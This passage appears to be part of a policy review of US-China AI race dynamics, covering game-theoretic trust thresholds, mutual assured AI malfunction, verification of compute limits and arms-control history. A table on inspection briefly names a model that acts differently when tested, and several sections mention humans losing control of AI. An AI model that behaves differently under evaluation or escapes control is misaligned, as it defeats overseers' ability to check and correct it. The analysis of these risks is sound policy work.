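Chinese superiority made participants less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance. Further analysis suggested that the weaker assurance on its own made them more willing to resist.

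Participants were initially unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so more power could make the threat much more believable. A state close to a decisive strategic advantage might not gain as much credibility this way. If its rival already thinks punishment for defiance is 95% likely, more power can raise that estimate by at most five percentage points, but it could reduce the rival's confidence in the assurance by much more.

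Reputation can help because other states can use it to judge a state's aims, and because it gives the state something to lose. After Germany defeated Austria and France, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and used a series of treaties to present Germany as a restrained power. Cebul and colleagues credit these steps with delaying an alliance between France and Russia, although Bismarck's successors later undid his work.

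They acknowledge that a reputation solves a commitment problem only if it stays valuable enough to make breaking a promise a net loss for the state, which is doubtful for an AI leader that expects lasting dominance. The survey could not test this because it asked ordinary citizens about a regional dispute in which China's advantage was limited.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a strategy in 2025 that relies much more on threats. In mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each state deters rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The argument has five steps:

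1. A state with the only superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and they would not trust its promise to use the system peacefully.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors.
3. Major powers can disrupt such a project, because frontier AI depends on large, vulnerable facilities.
4. Each state therefore warns the others that it will act against a recursion, beginning with limited measures and going further if they continue.
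5. Since every state expects its own project to fail in this way, none makes the attempt.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore argue that MAIM can work even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged its project. They want it to last for some years, until states can move to a more stable system that they can verify.

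MAIM also needs a conditional assurance that a state will not be sabotaged if it complies. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat should target especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the rival towards safer ones.

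Threatening to sabotage all of a state's AI work could provoke the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Suppose a state's ordinary AI programme is worth 3, and a bid for dominance is worth 6 if it succeeds and nothing if rivals sabotage it. If rivals will leave the ordinary programme alone, the state makes the bid only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If there is an 80% chance that rivals will sabotage the ordinary programme too, that programme is worth only 0.6, and the state makes the bid whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 10%.

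### Where is the red line?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It concludes that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

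Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, although "AGI" would be too vague. They add that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. States could begin with a rough limit and clarify it through regular talks.

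The comparison is only partly convincing. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious to everyone once it happens, but a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually, with no particular day on which the work stopped depending on humans. Its government might sincerely deny that the line had been crossed while a rival believed that it had.

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, also argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. If it turned out faster, they would use the same monitoring to support an earlier red line. An earlier line would allow more time to respond, but it would forbid more useful work and be harder to persuade states to accept.

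### Could rivals see a bid in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to track each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit. Mazarr likewise doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in any given year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of years without a bid. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two-thirds of alarms would be false.

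Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say that intelligence agencies will watch rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so states are better off with agreed limits, inspections and a known sequence of responses.

This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world that may not exist. But a state that has promised to act against a bid would lose credibility by ignoring an alarm, so it faces pressure to act on each one. MAIM would reduce the danger only if the added transparency prevented more mistaken attacks than the added pressure caused.

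### Would sabotage stay limited?

MAIM's supporters hope that a rival would stop after a small act of sabotage. If the rival protected its AI projects instead, other states would have to use stronger measures. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, a situation it describes as dangerously unstable.

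Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking. Each side would therefore have reason to hurry and hide its work, while watching for signs that it was running out of time to strike the other. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that gradual escalation would make intentions clearer. A rival that ignored repeated warnings, refused to negotiate and heavily fortified its projects would reveal that it wanted dominance. They also argue that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotaging it can be self-defence. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

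That advice conflicts with Mueller's. A government may protect its data centres from terrorists, thieves or an unprovoked attack, but under MAIM its rival could see this as preparation for a bid for AI dominance. The two governments would have to agree on how much security was normal, and each would want generous rules for itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. They see this as a reason to keep projects visible and vulnerable. They also believe the threat of sabotage would give governments a practical reason to accept inspections, which few would otherwise be quick to adopt.

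### Restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

In 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

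Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He proposes that the United States also invest in intelligence about foreign AI, keep up in AI development, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disable. He considers this last measure, which ranges from cybersecurity to disaster recovery, the most important. A state that can survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

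He argues that MAIM is based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when peace depended on neither superpower being able to gain by striking first. MAIM instead makes striking first a normal part of policy.

His proposal also suggests that a leader and a laggard could exchange the promises each most needs from the other. The laggard would promise not to sabotage the leader's programme, and the leader would promise not to use its power against the laggard later. But the laggard's promise would bind it immediately, while the leader's would matter only later, so the exchange would need some of the penalties or limits described in the previous sections.

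The case for Resilient Equilibrium also depends on AI developing in many small steps. Mazarr expects advances to arrive unevenly and new weapons and products to still take years to test and build, which would give each side time to adapt. If recursive self-improvement gave one state a decisive advantage within months, ordinary resilience might not help, and a state that had promised not to interfere would have given up one of its few remaining options. Keeping up in AI also means continuing to race to some extent, which brings the safety risks of haste.

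Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less of the rival. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow the race, and they want American leaders to keep as many choices open as possible, however AI develops.

This makes the strategy attractive when talks are failing, because the United States could begin without China's agreement. It would still need to consider how China would see the preparations, since a system that can defeat a rival's new weapons might also protect the United States from retaliation after an American attack. Riding out the race also does not prevent accidents caused by companies that rush, so the strategy works better alongside a safety agreement than as a substitute for one.

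### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Trust | Visibility | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after an attack | The rival believes that it will be safe if it does not attack | The victim can identify the attacker | AI does not suddenly remove the victim's ability to retaliate |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | States need not trust one another's aims, but must believe that rivals will leave permitted work alone | Rivals can recognise a bid before it succeeds | A bid takes long enough to detect and disrupt |
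| Resilient Equilibrium | Promises carry some weight, with other measures behind them | Each side can follow the other's progress and trace attacks | Power shifts gradually and unevenly |
| AGI Rideout | The strategy can begin without any | The state can identify new threats early enough to counter them | There is time to build countermeasures |

The disagreement over speed is the hardest to avoid. If AI advances gradually, a government can spread out its data centres, build backups and improve its ability to trace attacks without making a crisis much more likely. If one project could suddenly get far ahead, the same protection might convince a rival that it was about to lose its last chance to intervene. Governments have to decide how much protection to build before they know which situation they are in. They can reduce the danger by explaining the protection in advance, adding it gradually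 and offering the rival some way to check what is happening inside the data centres.

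## Testing whether an agreement to restrict AI would hold

A government that signs a restriction agreement is still tempted to race. It has to keep deciding whether to stay within the limits, based partly on what it expects its rival to do. Whether more trust would help depends on which of the two games from the first section it is playing, the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma.

### How sure a state must be of its rival

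Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival restricts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because the government does best by copying its rival. If q is the chance that the rival will restrict, restricting is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restricting is better only if q is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will therefore race, since it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restricting, even though it would much prefer both to restrict.

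The threshold is this high because a state that restricts alone gets nothing. Early warning of a breach or the ability to restart a paused programme quickly would help. If either raises the payoff from restricting alone to 1, restricting is worth 3q + 1 and the threshold falls to one-half. The government that was 60% sure its rival would restrict now complies, even though the rival is no more trustworthy.

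If racing alone pays 5 and the other payoffs keep their original values, racing is worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q for any probability q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so proof that the rival was complying would not help, and the payoffs have to change. For example, a penalty of 2 for cheating would bring the payoff from racing alone back to 3 and the threshold back to two-thirds.

In general, let m be the payoff from mutual restriction, a from racing alone, r from a mutual race and s from restricting alone. If m is greater than a and r is greater than s, the threshold is

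(r − s) / [(r − s) + (m − a)].

A state loses r − s by restricting while its rival races, and m − a by racing while its rival restricts. If m is less than a, no level of trust is enough. If s is greater than r and m is greater than a, the state restricts whatever its rival does.

Both governments have to pass this test, and they may rank the possible outcomes differently. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B prefers mutual restriction to racing alone, and a 90% chance that B would comply if it does. A then estimates a 63% chance that B will comply, just short of two-thirds, so A races. Friendly meetings are unlikely to raise that estimate much unless A also learns more about what B wants.

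To find out whether a government is racing mainly out of fear or because it wants the lead for its own sake, an analyst can ask whether it would still race if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Officials have reason to say no either way, so their conduct is better evidence. A government that races mainly out of fear should become more willing to slow down as its lead grows. If it speeds up instead, it probably wants the lead for its own sake. The organisers of a war game could also tell players that inspectors had confirmed the rival's compliance, then see whether the players still chose to race.

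### What makes the race a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues assume two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Each country chooses either a careful pace or a hurried one that neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a hurried one has a smaller chance, x. If either hurries, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

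By hurrying while its rival takes care, a country raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Its expected gain before counting the danger is therefore

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and an assurance game if c is greater than g. In the assurance game, the trust threshold is g/c.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hurried one. The gain, g, is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2.

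| Shared cost of hurrying, c | Game | Trust a country needs before it will take care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 3 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 5 | Assurance game | 40% |
| 10 | Assurance game | 20% |

The gap in value between first and second place matters as much as the danger. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building frontier models, and China more about using them widely. If a country could adopt AGI soon after its rival built it, second place might be worth 8 instead of 2. The gain from hurrying would then fall to 0.5, and at a shared cost of 3 the threshold would be 17%.

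They also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any of many rounds. Suppose both countries take care until one hurries, after which both hurry for good. If hurrying and taking care earn the same income until AGI arrives, cooperation holds when the shared cost, c, is greater than g multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a 10% chance per round and g at 2, c has to exceed only 0.2. A cost of 1, which made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma, is then enough to sustain cooperation.

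This is more hopeful than Fearon's example of the two gunslingers, because a cheat will probably not win before its rival responds. But the model assumes that the two countries have equal chances again once both hurry, whereas a year of secret work could leave a real cheat permanently ahead. The protection also weakens as AGI gets closer. If the chance per round rose to 60%, the shared cost would have to exceed 1.2.

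Cooperation in this model means developing AGI carefully, and one country still builds it first, so the model is a better test of an agreement to slow down than of a ban.

### The case that the problem is trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions common in arguments for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

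Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, that state would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it. A state has to survive all three dangers to benefit from winning. They conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to.

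They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restriction, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restricting alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the intended order is clear from the text.) The threshold is then one-ninth, or about 11%, which supports their view that inspections far from perfect could still be good enough.

Another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The thresholds differ because winning the race is hardly better than losing it in the payoff table, while in this example a winner that keeps control has nothing else to fear. So even if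 the race is an assurance game, states may need a lot of trust in each other to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they put more weight on verification. Their doubt is reasonable for reputational penalties, which a dominant state could ignore. It applies less to a state's ability to restart its own programme, because that ability does not depend on a rival's promise.

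### When a moratorium would serve each state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that wins while racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses avoids that risk but is more likely to be overtaken. The result depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

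It also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Lowest C at which each pauses if its rival does | Lowest C at which each pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
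| The winner takes everything, and there is twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, and there is little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the situation in the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 is Trust, where each state pauses only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pause. That likelihood must be about 79% if C is 2, but only about 20% if C is 5. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where both pause without any trust. More uncertainty lowers the thresholds because hurrying then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

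When one state is well ahead, the two states may want different things. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. With the other conditions as in the top row, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1, but the laggard also pauses only if C is above about 3.7. Between those values, in the range Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Better trust would not solve this, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause.

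As in RAND's model, one state still wins after a mutual pause, but more safely. If the winner takes everything, a state that is behind can expect little if it pauses. It might prefer a lasting ban, which would leave it roughly where it is now. The model also treats the race as a single decision in which only the winner's safety matters, but a loser that later built its own unsafe system could still cause a disaster.

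### What the dispute comes down to

The early games in Philip Root's 2026 sequence for RAND, described earlier, start from a prisoner's dilemma and leave the United States and China sabotaging each other. Root then adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. With these included, the two states may have reason to cooperate to keep AGI from spreading.

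*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and the intensity of the rivalry. Under this formula, pausing always lowers a state's security, so both states neglect safety. The formula has no term for a shared catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control of AI as a later one.

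Adding such a term changes the result. Suppose that racing raises a state's capability by 1, pausing leaves it the same, and any race lowers both states' payoffs by c, even if only one of them races. If its rival pauses, a state gains 1 − c by racing, so it prefers to pause if c is greater than 1. The trust threshold is then 1/c, or 50% if c is 2. The intensity of the rivalry does not affect this threshold unless racing also holds the rival back, for example through sabotage.

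The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. On that description, the two countries are in an assurance game with too little trust, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that races only out of fear of its rival would stop if it were sure the rival had stopped.

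The models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how leaders see the race. Analysts who expect a prisoner's dilemma assume that leaders see a large gain from winning and a small or distant danger, while those who expect an assurance game assume that leaders think even a winner could be ruined. Neither view is a fixed fact about AI, and Washington and Beijing may see the race differently. Because neither model has been proved right, a safer agreement would include the inspections that an assurance game requires, along with some penalties and benefits in case one side is in a prisoner's dilemma.

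### Giving the first cheat as little as possible

Aarne and Petrie, whose work on tamper-proof AI chips was described in the section on limiting future choices, propose comparing agreements by asking which one would least increase a state's chance of winning the race if it defected first.

In their model, two states keep roughly the present balance of power while both comply, which is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and both race. Let U be the value of winning that race, d the chance that it ends in catastrophe for both, and w the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. The agreement holds if

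U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Suppose that the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state then gains by cheating only if it would have at least a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, this threshold falls to about 56%, but raising the chance of catastrophe to 33% brings it back to about 75%. If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U, which is a third when U is 1.5, a state does not gain by cheating even if it is certain to win a race that avoids catastrophe.

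Aarne and Petrie use this test to compare an agreement that relies on verification with one in which chips enforce the rules. Enforcement by chips can make cheating more attractive, because a state that secretly finds a way around the rules can advance while its rival's chips remain locked. Under verification alone, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the breach. Suppose the cheating state would have a 60% chance of winning under verification and an 80% chance under chip enforcement. With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 under verification and 1.08 under chip enforcement, so only the verification agreement holds.

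Chips that refused to run forbidden work would be better than verification alone if a few hours of cheating were enough to gain lasting dominance or cause a disaster, because detection would then come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not find this scenario especially plausible if monitoring is close to real time. Verification alone also leaves each side with many unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be very fast. Fear of such a race would give states more reason to comply, but a collapse would do more harm.

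A state that is already ahead may not want to sign. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and the chance of catastrophe, d, is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would sign if it thought d was above about 17%, or if the state that is behind offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

Aarne and Petrie admit that their model unrealistically treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war or a takeover by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%, because a state would lose less if its cheating failed. A promise by the winner to treat the loser well could therefore make cheating slightly more tempting. But a binding promise would also make winning less valuable. If winning were worth 1.2 instead of 1.5, the limit would rise to about 90%.

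### Why a sound agreement can stop working

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan shows how an agreement can fail even if neither side changes its aims. Each state must spend enough on monitoring to deter the other from secretly racing ahead. The agreement can last only while monitoring costs each state no more than it gains from the agreement.

At the start of Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It takes this long because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to learn from as the gap closes. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months of secret work. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the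 burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

| Change to the example | How long states could keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both carry out extra safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They could not sustain it even at the start |

The more equal the rivals, the sooner the follower could catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan compares these results with Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. None of the versions in the table lasts that long.

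The dates come from assumed payoffs and costs, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more convincing, because a larger stock of chips makes secret work faster whatever the exact numbers. An agreement that also limited new chips should therefore last longer than one that limited only training runs.

### Which payoff or belief each tool changes

The tools from earlier sections affect different parts of the calculation. The table uses the first example, where a state needed to be about 67% sure that its rival would comply, and assumes that each tool changes a payoff by 1.

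| Tool | What it changes | Trust the state then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals and inspection results | The belief that the rival will comply | Still 67%, but the state is more likely to have it |
| Benefits that continue while both comply | Mutual restriction rises from 4 to 5 | 50% |
| A penalty or deposit that a cheat loses | Racing alone falls from 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Early warning, or the ability to restart quickly | Restricting alone rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
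| A binding promise of restraint by whoever wins | Restricting alone rises from 0 to 1, and racing alone falls from 3 to 2 | 33% |
| Evidence that any race endangers both sides | Every outcome with a race falls by 1 | 50% |
| A threat of sabotage that might also hit a state that complies | Racing alone falls from 3 to 2, and mutual restriction from 4 to 3 | 67% |

The restraint that Patell and Guest propose would make an agreement more likely to hold because it helps the loser and makes victory less tempting, but only if both states expect the winner to keep its word. The threat of sabotage does not build trust unless it comes with an assurance that permitted work is safe from sabotage. Technology sharing can serve the same purpose as early warning, by keeping the state that is behind close enough to return to the race.

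An early offer doesn't change these payoffs by itself, but it can keep a state's payoff for racing alone from rising. If a growing lead raised that payoff from 3 to 3.5, the state would have to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 67%, for holding back to be its better choice.

If racing alone is worth 5, signals, inspections and a fast restart are not enough, even together. The state needs some mix of benefits, penalties, restraint and danger that makes mutual restriction worth more than racing alone. Benefits worth 1 and a penalty of 1 would make mutual restriction worth 5 and racing alone worth 4. Trust would then matter again, and the state would need to be 67% sure that its rival would comply.

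### When a government sees little danger in racing

A rival's promises cannot persuade a government that racing is dangerous. In RAND's model, if hurrying causes no shared harm, an outcome where both countries race is worth exactly as much as one where both take care. An agreement then has no shared gain to protect, and each country still hopes to win by hurrying. A government that expected a faster race to bring prosperity sooner might even prefer racing to a perfectly enforced agreement.

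In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer. A government might share this view, and would then see less reason to sign an agreement to slow down.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn of three dangers: the rival could win, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of AI. A president who dismissed the risk of losing control might still take the risk of war seriously, so negotiators can show that racing is dangerous without first winning the argument about uncontrollable AI.

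Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI is rising. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration later that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These events show that the subject has become part of ordinary politics, but they are weaker evidence that leaders now think a catastrophe would be bad enough, or likely enough, to justify giving up a chance of winning the race.

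Even leaders who accept the danger may not respond to it as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), competing players chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied how large the risk could become, but the players' unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to it. Governments may behave differently, because the players were individuals who each faced a private risk instead of a shared catastrophe. If governments behave similarly, evidence of danger will have the least effect on a state that is falling behind, and negotiators would do better to give that state a secure position than to repeat the warning.

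## Designing inspection, stages and penalties

A restriction agreement depends on inspection, but a state that opens its sites to inspectors may also show a rival where to strike. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They say fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, yet states usually refuse.

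### How inspection can make a deal unsafe

In one model, state B could arm itself and state A might monitor it. Inspections must have a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter B, but they must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose B would gain 3 by arming undetected and lose 2 if caught. If t is the chance of detection, B complies when 3(1 − t) is no more than 2t, so t must be at least 60%. Keeping the deal is worth 6 to A. Attacking B is worth 4 without inspections and 4 + 3t with them, because of what A learns, so A keeps the deal only if t is at most about 67%. Inspections with a 60% to 67% chance of detection would therefore satisfy both. If inspections revealed more, raising the value of attacking to 4 + 4t, A would keep the deal only if t were at most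 50%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing that helps an attacker, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can accept more inspections. A deal may need no inspectors if satellites and spies already show enough. The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the limit. A cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since one hidden bomb changes the balance less.

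### What happened in earlier arms races

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed otherwise. Iraq had hidden so much that American intelligence could not tell from outside whether the programmes had stopped. Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work but also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons work to hide.

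Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, so checking a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown that its military stores were dangerously low. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

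The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the later SALT I talks, once satellites could monitor compliance. Medium-range missiles were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The two sides then signed the INF Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty used equipment that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

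Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 may have helped too. Vaynman has since argued that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all spending in the races, so it does not measure how much the trade-off caused. Their comparisons within each period are better evidence, because the same governments, at about the same time, accepted limits they could check from outside and rejected limits that required intrusive inspectors.

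### Does AI ease the trade-off?

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests asking how closely inspectors would have to look and what other secrets they would see. For large data centres, the answers are fairly encouraging. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues think about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. Like battleships, these sites are big and slow to build. Private companies own many of them, so an inspector would see fewer military secrets than in a weapons factory.

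The work inside them is harder to inspect without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and how a state uses its models. Because AI runs through the whole economy and the armed forces, this access would expose secrets far beyond the scope of the agreement. An inspector in a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about a country's conventional forces.

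Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

AI therefore probably eases the trade-off for limits on computing and worsens it for limits on what models can do or how governments use them. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. The tamper-proof chip enclosures described earlier could serve the same purpose as the INF sensor.

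A neutral inspectorate could also help if it told each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to trust its staff, and the history of the UN inspectors in Iraq gives them reason for doubt. States could also limit inspections to places where the risk is tolerable. The 2015 deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but gave inspectors no routine access to military bases. An AI agreement that left out military networks would be easier to sign, but a state could then hide a training run on those networks.

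### What inspectors could check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement with a detailed verification plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the plan, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. The table lists the plan's main methods, along with tests of models, and ways a state might evade each.

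| What inspectors check | How they check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Power use, open-source intelligence and inspections at short notice | Small sites, or sites with their own power supply |
| Chip stocks | Factory records, compulsory reporting and supply-chain tracking | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Training runs | Monitoring of whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Training disguised as service to customers |
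| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | A small, loyal team that works in secret |
| Model behaviour | Tests of what a model can and will do | A model that acts differently when tested, or one the state never shows |

Stricter limits on training runs are harder to police because breaking them takes less computing, which fits in a smaller secret site. Suppose each chip performs 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a leading chip of 2025. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 58 days. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, would need only 100 chips for the same time, and those would fit in one server room.

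A stolen model is even harder to detect, because the thief does not need to repeat the original training run. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know that a state had copied a rival's best system.

### When better algorithms outrun a limit

Limits on computing power work only while computing power is a good guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

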